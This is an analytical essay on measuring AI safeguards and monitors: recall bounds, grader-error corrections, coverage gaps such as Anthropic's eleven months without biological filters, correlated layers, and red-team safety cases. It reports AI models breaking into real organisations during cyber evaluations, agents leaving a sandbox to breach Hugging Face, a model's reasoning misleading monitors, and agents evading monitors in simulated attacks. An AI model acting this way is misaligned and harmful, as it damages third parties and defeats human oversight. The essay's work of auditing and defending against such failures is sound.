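Catching 37 out of 37 and catching five out of five both score 100%, but a supervisor that misses almost half of all sabotage would still catch five out of five about one time in 20. The set with the most realistic sessions therefore gives the weakest statistical evidence.

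The bounds allow only for sampling error, meaning chance differences in which sessions ended up in the test. They would apply to real sabotage only if the sessions were a random sample of it, but Anthropic knows of no real cases, so models or people made up the sessions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the results of the agent's commands in the largest set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the AI Security Institute's sessions. Both models are much older than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were mainly using by then, and a stronger model might hide its intentions better. For the last set, Anthropic altered real sessions that offered good opportunities for malicious actions, but it didn't test successive versions against a monitor, which a determined saboteur might do.

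The sessions may also resemble one another. Suppose the 187 sessions were variations on 20 scenarios, and the supervisor caught or missed all the variations of a scenario together. The test would then amount to 20 trials. If the supervisor missed two scenarios, the recall would be 90%, but the lower bound would fall from 87% to 72%. A developer who publishes the number of separate scenarios as well as sessions lets readers check for this.

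Anthropic has since extended the monitoring. According to a summary of its August risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in agents' work reach a monitor at some point, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. The rise from "more than 10%" in February to half is only a rough comparison, because the February figure counts actions rather than tokens. The number of sessions read is up from about 20, but is still tiny compared with February's 10,000 weekly flags.

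### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Random samples work badly when the harm happened only a handful of times in a very large log. Anthropic had such a case in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and some attacked real organisations.

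The usual summary is three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the 141,006 are evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents happened in six of those runs, four of which hit the same organisation. That makes a difference to the sampling. If k runs contain an incident and an auditor reads a random share f of all runs, she misses every one of them with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. For a 95% chance of including at least one, she needs

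f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If each of the three incidents had happened in a single run (k = 3), she would have to read 63% of all runs, about 89,000. With the actual six runs, she needs to read 39%, about 55,000. But finding one incident wouldn't tell her about the others. For a 95% chance that her sample includes all three, she needs to read about 97.5% of the runs, because two of the incidents happened in a single run each.

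If she could read only 1% of the runs, or 1,410, she would have a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. If she found no incidents, she could correctly say that at most 298 of the 141,006 runs contained one. A failure rate of about 0.2% would be excellent for many purposes, but here each failure could be a break-in at a real company.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so outsiders can't work out how likely those reviews were to catch an incident. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months, from April to July.

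The sampling formula also assumes that the list of runs is complete, but Anthropic's was not. The July review relied on a search by AI agents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch. If so, reading all 141,006 runs would not have uncovered the fourth incident. Casar (2026) had asked which period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 covered, and wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered.

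Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much better evidence than the July review, and it includes a small test of recall, since the search found all four known incidents. But finding four out of four shows only that recall is at least 47%, at 95% confidence, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. If ten incidents were hidden among the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan passed over, an auditor would have to review a random sample of about 122 million transcripts, or 26%, for a 95% chance of including even one incident. When incidents are this rare, it is better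 to search where they are likely and to test the search by planting transcripts of constructed incidents among the real transcripts. The people who run the search should not know which transcripts the auditor planted.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the auditor recognises every harmful conversation she reads. At the volumes above, models do most of the reading, and they make mistakes. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports some that Anthropic has described. A grading model may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or rate a harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning. In August 2026, Anthropic tested how well a model judged research proposals in AI safety, and the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging a proposal is probably harder than spotting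 a dangerous answer, so this result doesn't tell us how often safety graders are right, but it is a reason to measure their errors before relying on them.

Even a good grader can distort the estimate badly when harm is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people have confirmed that 500 of the conversations a monitor flagged are harmful. A model then grades the 100,000 conversations the monitor did not flag and marks 1,500 (1.5%) as harmful. If all the model's labels are correct, the monitor caught 500 of 2,000 harmful conversations, a recall of 25%.

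Now suppose that a separate check by people shows that the grader marks 90% of harmful conversations and also marks 1% of harmless ones by mistake. One per cent of nearly 100,000 harmless conversations is almost 1,000 false marks, which means that most of the 1,500 are wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. If p is the true share of harmful items, s the share of harmful items that the grader marks and e the share of harmless items that it marks by mistake, then the share it marks overall is

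q = p · s + (1 − p) · e

and solving for p gives the *Rogan-Gladen* estimate:

p = (q − e) / (s − e)

Here that is (1.5% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.56%. This lowers the estimate of harmful conversations the monitor missed from 1,500 to about 560, and puts its recall at 47%.

The correction is very sensitive to e. If people had found that the grader wrongly marked five of 500 harmless conversations, the two-sided 95% interval for e would run from 0.3% to 2.3%. At the low end, the monitor would have missed about 1,300 harmful conversations, and its recall would be 28%. For any e above 1.5%, the formula gives a negative number of harmful conversations, which means that false marks alone could explain everything the grader found. An auditor who uses this correction for a rare harm therefore needs people to grade thousands of harmless conversations to measure an error rate of about 1% precisely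 enough.

She also has to assume that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in her sample as it did in the check. If people checked the grader on short English chats and the sample is full of long programming sessions, the correction may make the estimate worse.

Human graders also make mistakes. Anthropic found that automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but its reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor who treated the reviewers' verdicts as the truth would have counted those correct flags as errors by the monitors. A second person can grade part of the sample without seeing the first person's verdicts, and the rate of disagreement gives at least a rough idea of how far to trust either of them.

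### Many cheap grades and a few careful ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more direct way to combine a model's grades with people's. The model grades everything, people grade a random part of the same material, and the auditor uses the overlap to measure how far the model is off on average. She then subtracts that error from the model's overall result:

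estimate = (model's average over all items) − (average of model's grade minus human grade, over the items people graded)

Suppose that a monitor raised 10,000 flags and an auditor wants to know its precision. A grading model grades all 10,000 and judges 2,000 (20%) to be real. People then grade a random 400. The model judged 88 of those 400 to be real (22%), but the people judged only 72 to be real (18%), so the model's figure is four percentage points too high. The auditor subtracts those four points from 20% and estimates the precision at 16%. The human grades alone would have given 18%. The corrected estimate is lower because the model's grades show that the 400 happened to include a slightly higher share of suspicious flags than the full 10,000.

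She also gets a narrower margin of error. With human grades alone, the 95% margin is about 3.8 percentage points either way. For the combined estimate, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

(variance of the model's grades)/N + (variance of model's grade minus human grade)/n

where N is 10,000 and n is 400. If the model and the people disagree on 32 of the 400, the margin is about 2.9 points. To get the same precision from human grades alone, people would have had to read about 700 flags.

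The gain depends on how rarely the model and the people disagree, compared with how common harm is. In the earlier example of the unflagged conversations, only 0.56% were harmful and the grader disagreed with the truth on about 1%. Using its grades in this formula would make the margin more than a third wider than using the human grades alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's grades less weight when they are noisy. But no formula can produce a precise estimate from 400 human grades if only two of those conversations are harmful.

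Unlike Rogan-Gladen, the method doesn't need error rates from another test, because people grade a random sample of the material the auditor wants to measure. The sample must be random, because if people grade only the cases that look interesting, the average error they find applies only to those cases.

### Whether test items resemble real use

The four sets of test sessions in Anthropic's February figures raise a problem that affects almost every published recall figure. A monitor's recall differs from one kind of harm to another, and its overall recall is an average weighted by how often each kind occurs. Testers usually have to build their own harmful examples, because real ones are rare, private or both, so they choose the weights in the test set.

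Suppose a filter catches 99% of crude requests and 60% of carefully disguised ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its recall is about 80%. The same filter's recall would be 91% in traffic where 80% of harmful requests are crude, and 68% where 80% are disguised. If a company reported recall separately for each kind, readers could apply their own weights, although nobody knows the real mix very well. Average recall also doesn't reflect how dangerous each kind is, and the people who take the trouble to disguise a request may well be the ones most able to act on the answer.

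Test items can also be too short. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, begins by noting that "safer than its predecessor" only means a better score on tests that somebody built. According to Ryan, the company argues that single-prompt tests miss harm that builds up gradually, since a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Kumari reports that Anthropic therefore recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation.

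Longer conversations give a model more chances to answer badly, even when the user isn't trying to get around its safeguards. If a model gave a bad answer to 3% of messages at random, a ten-message conversation would contain at least one bad answer 26% of the time. Real users also learn from the replies they get. In its own study, Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from about 2% to 65% across models with a single prompt, and from about 8% to 88% over several turns. The models also ranked in a different order, which suggests that a buyer can't estimate multi-turn results by adding a fixed amount to single-prompt scores. The study measured how models answer, not what a separate filter would catch.

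A test can also alter the behaviour it is meant to measure. Anthropic simulated the situation behind one of its incidents, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in the simulation about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they first stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, and calls building tests that are representative of a model's behaviour in use an open research problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested.

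Companies can run their monitors on recordings of real incidents instead of invented test items. Anthropic did this with the three July incidents. The cyber filters shipped with one of its public models would have blocked all three, and the filters for Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Some new offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's reasoning misled them. Recordings of real incidents are as realistic as test items can be, but three is a small sample. Blocking all three supports a recall of at least 37%, and blocking two supports a recall of at least 14%.

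OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. In some of the simulated attacks, advanced agents try to evade or disable the monitors, according to Kumari. OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

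A warning 30 hours ahead would have been very valuable. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what had happened in the incident, so the replay mainly shows that the company has dealt with a failure it already understood. The replay also covers only one event, however many agents and messages that event involved. Diario TI adds that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

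A newer incident is better evidence because OpenAI had no recording of it to use in preparing the monitors. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Counting such catches still does not give a recall figure, because OpenAI would learn of an escape that its monitors missed only if something else revealed it.

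## Activity the safeguard never covers, and the combined effect of several layers

Recall measures how well a filter does on the conversations that reach it. If a company routes some conversations around the filter, the filter's recall stays the same, and an auditor who samples from the filter's log will learn nothing about them. The auditor also needs to know the safeguard's *coverage*, the share of relevant activity to which the company applies it.

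### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a year, and 500,000 of them come through a route that leaves no entry in the filter's log. An auditor draws 300 conversations from the log and finds that the filter ran properly on all of them. At 95% confidence, she can say that it failed to run on at most 1% of the 9.5 million logged conversations. But the filter may have skipped all 500,000 unlogged ones, so the failure rate for all ten million could be as high as 5.9%. If she tested 300,000 logged conversations and again found no failures, that limit would drop to 5.0%, and no sample from this log could bring it below 5%.

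In general, if c is the share of activity in the log, the true failure rate is

c · (failure rate inside the log) + (1 − c) · (failure rate outside it)

and a sample from the log gives information only about the first rate. The weighting rule for recall can't help either, because an item with no chance of selection has no weight at all.

The auditor in this example knows that 500,000 conversations are missing, but a real auditor usually wouldn't, because the log would show 9.5 million entries and look complete. The missing conversations may also be riskier than the rest, because engineers tend to build separate routes for purposes such as experiments or urgent repairs, and they may have turned the safeguard off for the same reason.

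### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its risk report of 14 August 2026. The gap was on the human feedback platforms where people talk to the company's models and rate the answers, the source of the 133 million exchanges mentioned earlier. According to The Next Web, the filters that block help with biological weapons ran on none of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with such filters, until April 2026. The vast majority of the roughly 50,000 people with access could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

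The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the filters would have caught. In Anthropic's words, the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor sampling from the filters' records would therefore have found nothing wrong in any of the eleven months. Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts.

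Outside vendors had recruited and vetted the 50,000 people. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that many of these vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic said in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, such as a red-teaming job, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers.

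Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The platforms were therefore missing from both the filters' log and the list of places where the company looked for risk. If either had included them, the company could have noticed that they were missing from the other.

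### What the search of the transcripts supports

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially *dual-use*, meaning the information could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

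The search's one real strength is that the model read all 133 million exchanges. A random sample would have been almost useless here, because an auditor who found nothing harmful in 3,000 random exchanges still could not rule out 130,000 harmful ones in the full set.

But the conclusion depends on the screening model's recall, and neither The Next Web nor Clubic reports a figure for it. If the model flags a share r of harmful conversations and there were k of them, the probability that it would miss them all is (1 − r)^k. The table shows what a clean result would rule out at different levels of recall, assuming staff correctly judged whatever the model flagged.

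| Assumed recall of the screening | Harmful conversations ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 14 or more |
| 5% | 59 or more |

The search is good evidence against widespread, open misuse, because even a poor screening model would probably have flagged some conversations if hundreds of people had asked how to make a weapon. It is much weaker evidence against one careful person. The formula assumes that the model misses each conversation independently, but if someone wrote 20 conversations in a style that the model classifies as ordinary biology, it could miss all 20. The model screened what people wrote, so it may have been more likely to miss a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

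Another weak point is that staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If all 30 were harmless in intent, up to 34 of the 378 could still have involved real misuse, by the same calculation as for a company's security controls. If outside contractors carried out any of these exercises, an attacker would also have been hardest to spot here, because the job was to ask about weapons. A specialist would need a few days to read the remaining 348, which seems worth doing given the size of the gap.

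Those exercises could also have helped Anthropic measure the missing recall. Suppose the assignment records showed that red-teamers had tried to get dangerous biological help in 500 conversations (an invented number), and Sonnet 5 had flagged 378 of them. Its recall on those conversations would be about 76%. That estimate would cover only people who were not trying to hide from the screening, but it would be better than none.

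### Why one gap makes others more likely

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, and a rough calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose an auditor thinks a company's process for finding its own gaps is equally likely to have a 30% chance or a 5% chance of finding a given gap each month. A gap has a 2% chance of lasting eleven months under the better process (0.7^11) and a 57% chance under the worse one (0.95^11). When she learns of a gap that did last eleven months, she should put the probability of the worse process at about 97%. Any other gaps are then likely to last long as well.

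The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes more examples from the same risk report. Anthropic's offline monitoring does not cover all employees, or all use of computer clusters with very sensitive resources. The company also misconfigured filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

These problems came to light largely by chance, and a company that finds its gaps that way will probably find the most noticeable ones first. One employee whose use of AI was not monitored had an agent start further agents on a sensitive cluster, and staff noticed when those agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic discovered the problem with the training data while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors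 had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it needed the tip. The office of Rep. Casar similarly complains that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

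### Testing whether the records are complete

Auditors call a record *complete* if it contains everything it should. To test whether a filter's log is complete, the auditor starts from a list that doesn't depend on the filter, like the librarian's computer list of returned books, and looks for each item in the log. If she started from the log instead, she would find a match for every entry but miss the gaps, because the log contains only what the filter checked.

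An AI company keeps several such lists for other reasons, and each has holes of its own.

| Independent record | Use it should show | Use it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Paying customers | Staff, contractors and free users |
| Compute | Every answer generated on the company's machines | A stolen model running elsewhere |
| Network traffic | Requests from outside | Requests that start inside the network |
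| Payments to vendors | Contractors whom the company pays for | Anyone using a stolen key |

Billing records would have been little help in finding Anthropic's gap, because the company was paying the contractors for their work and not charging them for access. Records of payments to the vendors would have led an auditor directly to the platforms. Compute records are usually the best starting point, since a model can't produce an answer without using a processor.

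The first test is to compare totals. Suppose a company's servers generated 1,000 billion tokens in a month and the filter's log accounts for 962 billion. The auditor asks the company to explain the other 38 billion. Managers show her approved exemptions for 21 billion and a test programme for another nine billion. That leaves eight billion tokens, or 0.8% of the total, unexplained. She can now investigate that gap, though she doesn't yet know whether it includes anything harmful.

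Next, she traces individual requests. If both systems give each request the same identifier, a script can match all of them. Otherwise, she draws a sample from the compute records. If the filter skips 0.1% of traffic, she needs about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including one that it skipped. But gaps often affect a whole platform, as at Anthropic, where the filters ran on none of the traffic from the human feedback platforms. So she should also trace a few requests from every route into the model, however small. At Anthropic, tracing a single request from those platforms in any of the eleven months would have revealed the gap, though the hard part was getting the platforms onto the list of routes.

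She also needs an inventory of exemptions, meaning every setting, permission or list of trusted users that turns a safeguard off or weakens it. For each one, she records its purpose, its owner, its expiry date and everything else it turns off. Then she compares the purpose with the traffic that uses the exemption. For example, she should quickly notice a flag for internal use that appears on millions of messages from outside contractors. This comparison takes little effort and doesn't require judging whether any conversation was harmful.

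A completeness test can also run continuously. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosures, recommends keeping the logs on even when someone turns the blocking off. A separate service would write a receipt before each request goes through, and a program would check that the receipts match the records on the other side. The post also suggests regularly sending known violations through a filter to check that it raises an alert. Sending such a test item through each route checks the blocking and the logging together. If there is no alert, the auditor knows without any statistics that something is wrong. An alert shows only that the route was covered at that moment, so she still has to measure recall separately.

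None of this works if the auditor takes her list from the company's own description. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Such a reader can find a weak argument or a contradiction, but has little chance of noticing a platform that the document leaves out. A reviewer who had read the February report in the same way would have faced that problem.

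### Coverage, recall and response

A monitor prevents harm only if it sees the harmful conversation, flags it, and someone then does something about it. For the system as a whole,

share of harmful use stopped = coverage × recall × share of alerts acted on

Suppose a monitor covers 95% of harmful conversations, flags 90% of those it sees, and staff act in time on 80% of the correct alerts. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the monitor sees 950 and flags 855, and staff act in time on 684. The system stops about 68% of harmful conversations, even though each of the three rates is at least 80%.

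The company might spend a year improving the monitor's recall from 90% to 99%, which would raise the total to 75%. If it instead hired more reviewers and acted on 95% of correct alerts, the total would rise to 81%. The total can never exceed the smallest factor, so a company that publishes only its recall may be reporting on the part of the system that needs the least work. For a filter that blocks automatically, the share of correct alerts acted on is close to 100%, provided that blocking is switched on.

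Each factor has to be measured on harmful conversations, but companies often measure it on something else. Coverage is the easiest to get wrong. A monitor may run on 95% of all traffic but only half of the harmful traffic, if people with bad intentions are more common on the routes it doesn't cover. The product would then be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. Similarly, staff may respond to 80% of all alerts but a smaller share of the correct ones, because those can be more complicated.

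Some systems have more than three steps. Anthropic's internal monitoring, for example, has a stage that discards common false alarms, and the company's February tests left this stage out. thezvi describes results from the August report, in which the stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the correct alerts. A company may still be right to accept this loss, because researchers who receive 185 times as many false alarms will not read them carefully. But the share of correct alerts that survives this stage should be included when the rates for each step are multiplied together.

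Partial coverage is less of a problem if it is random. One of Anthropic's internal monitors looks at a 25% subsample of certain potentially consequential actions. If the selection is random and a model misbehaves in ten such actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.75^10). If the company instead exempts a whole category of use, the chance of seeing misbehaviour there is zero, however many actions the model takes. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some agents' work in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. thezvi argues that it should randomly check at least a small share of everything, including activity that looks harmless. This would help because even a 1% random check of a category would eventually notice a problem that keeps recurring.

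### Two layers that each miss 10%

Companies use several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a real-time filter and an offline monitor each cover all conversations and each miss 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful conversations. Most claims that layers make a system very safe rely on this calculation, which is often too optimistic.

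If m is the share that each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Share that gets past both layers | Out of 10,000 harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 370 |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 10% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of harmful conversations that get through, compared with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the second layer catches nothing that the first one missed.

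It may seem that two teams could avoid this by building their layers separately. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why that isn't enough, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Engineers at the time hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program, so that a mistake by one team would not matter. Eckhardt and Lee let θ(x) stand for the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two programs written separately then both fail on that input with a probability of θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

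average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others for every team, programs from separate teams will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams never communicate.

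The same argument applies to filters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful requests are carefully disguised, and that each of two filters misses 60 of these and 40 of the 900 plain ones, or 10% of all requests. Suppose also that the filters' misses are independent within each group. Both filters then miss about 36 disguised requests (60% × 60% × 100) and about two plain ones, for a total of 38, or 3.8%. That is almost the same as the result for a correlation of 0.3, even though no one copied anyone else's work.

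In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The experiment used ordinary software, and the size of the effect may differ for AI monitors. But monitors often have more in common than those students' programs did, since a company may build several of them on its own models and train them on the same examples of harm.

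Dependence between layers can also work in a company's favour. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs written by teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, one layer might check the text of a conversation and another only account activity over several weeks. A user who disguises a question well may still have an unusual pattern of activity. A company therefore has reason to choose layers that differ, even if one of them has somewhat lower recall on its own.

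An auditor can measure dependence by running both layers on the same harmful test items. The second layer has to see every item, including those the first would have blocked, or she can't compare the two. Suppose each layer misses 50 of 500 items, and 19 of the misses are shared. Independence would predict five. The second layer catches 90% of all the items, but only 31 of the 50 that the first one missed, or 62%. She should use 62% as the second layer's catch rate when it stands behind the first. She also needs a fairly large test. With 100 items and no shared misses, she could not rule out a joint miss rate of almost 3%, about three times the 1% that independence would predict.

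Even a careful joint test leaves out failures caused by something the layers share, such as a configuration setting. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, blocking and later review should have been two separate chances to catch a dangerous request, but one flag disabled both. If five independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they let through one in 100,000. But if 1% of harmful requests arrive by a route on which someone has switched off all five layers, the system lets through slightly more than one in 100, about a thousand times as many. Adding a sixth layer behind the same switch would make almost no difference.

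## What red-team tests can predict when attackers adapt and systems change

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, a determined attacker's chance of getting past it is much higher than 1%, because he can reword a request until one version gets through and then use the same approach for his next question. Sampling works because the untested cases resemble the tested ones, apart from chance differences, but an attacker looks for cases that don't resemble the tested ones.

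### Why the average failure rate misleads

Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 disguised requests. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. At one try a minute, 3,000 tries take 50 hours. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, which usually improves their chances.

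What an attacker can do after his first success also matters. Suppose two filters each miss one disguised request in 1,000. The first filter's misses follow no pattern, so the attacker has to start again for every new question. The second misses every request written in one unusual style. A random test gives both filters the same score, but once somebody discovers the style, anyone who learns it can get past the second filter every time.

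Random testing is still the right way to measure safeguards against people who don't adapt, such as someone who asks one dangerous question and gives up when the model refuses. For determined attackers, a tester needs to know how much time, skill or money it takes to get past the safeguards, and how long the company takes to notice and fix the weakness. She also needs to know how widely the attacker's method works, since some methods unlock a single answer while a *universal jailbreak* works on most questions in a field.

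How often attackers have a working jailbreak depends on how much effort it takes to find one and how quickly the company fixes it. If somebody finds a new universal jailbreak every 60 days on average and the company fixes each one after six days, one is available about 10% of the time. The company could cut this to 5% by halving its repair time or by making jailbreaks take twice as long to find.

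Auditors have to measure repair time from when attackers can first use a vulnerability. When contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, the exposure lasted roughly two weeks, while the company's response took 90 minutes. An auditor who timed only the response would understate the exposure by a factor of more than 200.

### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 as a five-step process. In the first three steps, a company states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards it plans to use, and collects evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess what the company gathered.

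The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make a good result obsolete. In the fifth, the company decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify its claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. A company with excellent red-team results but no plan to repeat the tests would fail this step. AISI also sees value in letting third parties criticise the justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details.

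A company could follow all five steps and still not know how much red-teaming is enough. If attackers need 50 hours to get past the safeguards, whether that is a strong result depends on what they gain and how patient they are.

### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to answer that question. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

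Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected model, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered and the hours spent getting around the safeguards.

Constantly banning red-teamers' accounts would disrupt the main test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer also updates its defences after every three answered requests, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner. Without these updates, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer in one afternoon,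 whereas the experts estimate that a real novice could use only about three a day.

The developer combines the curves and feeds them into a model of risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The safeguards change only p(t), by making everything take longer:

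p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time the red team needed. So if a novice has some chance of success after 20 days with an unguarded model, and the safeguards add 40 days, he needs 60 days for the same chance.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and anyone who persists to the end has a 5% chance of success.

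| Assistant | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 0.3 |
| With safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.05 |

The *uplift*, the risk that the assistant adds, is 0.045 successes per year with safeguards and 0.295 without them, so the safeguards remove about 85% of it. Whether that is enough depends on a threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a value for T, but have the developer derive it by translating the risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, such as expected deaths per year. If T were 0.02 successes per year, the developer could not release the assistant until its safeguards were tiresome enough that at most 5% of novices would persist.

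The developer also has to stay below the threshold after release, when far more people start looking for ways around the safeguards. It therefore keeps red-teaming, lets the testers use whatever attackers could find or buy online, and commits to fixing a dangerous deployment within a month. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that a programme that rewards people for reporting jailbreaks could provide continuous evidence of how well the safeguards are holding up.

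To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the answers. The developer could therefore improve the safeguards or restrict access before then.

### The assumptions that carry the result

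The red team's hours are the best-measured part of this calculation, but other inputs can matter as much. In the invented example, if 30% of novices rather than 10% would persist for 60 days, the uplift would more than triple, to 0.145. Red-team tests can't measure how long novices would persist. The safety case takes that figure from experts' judgement, along with the number of attempts and the damage.

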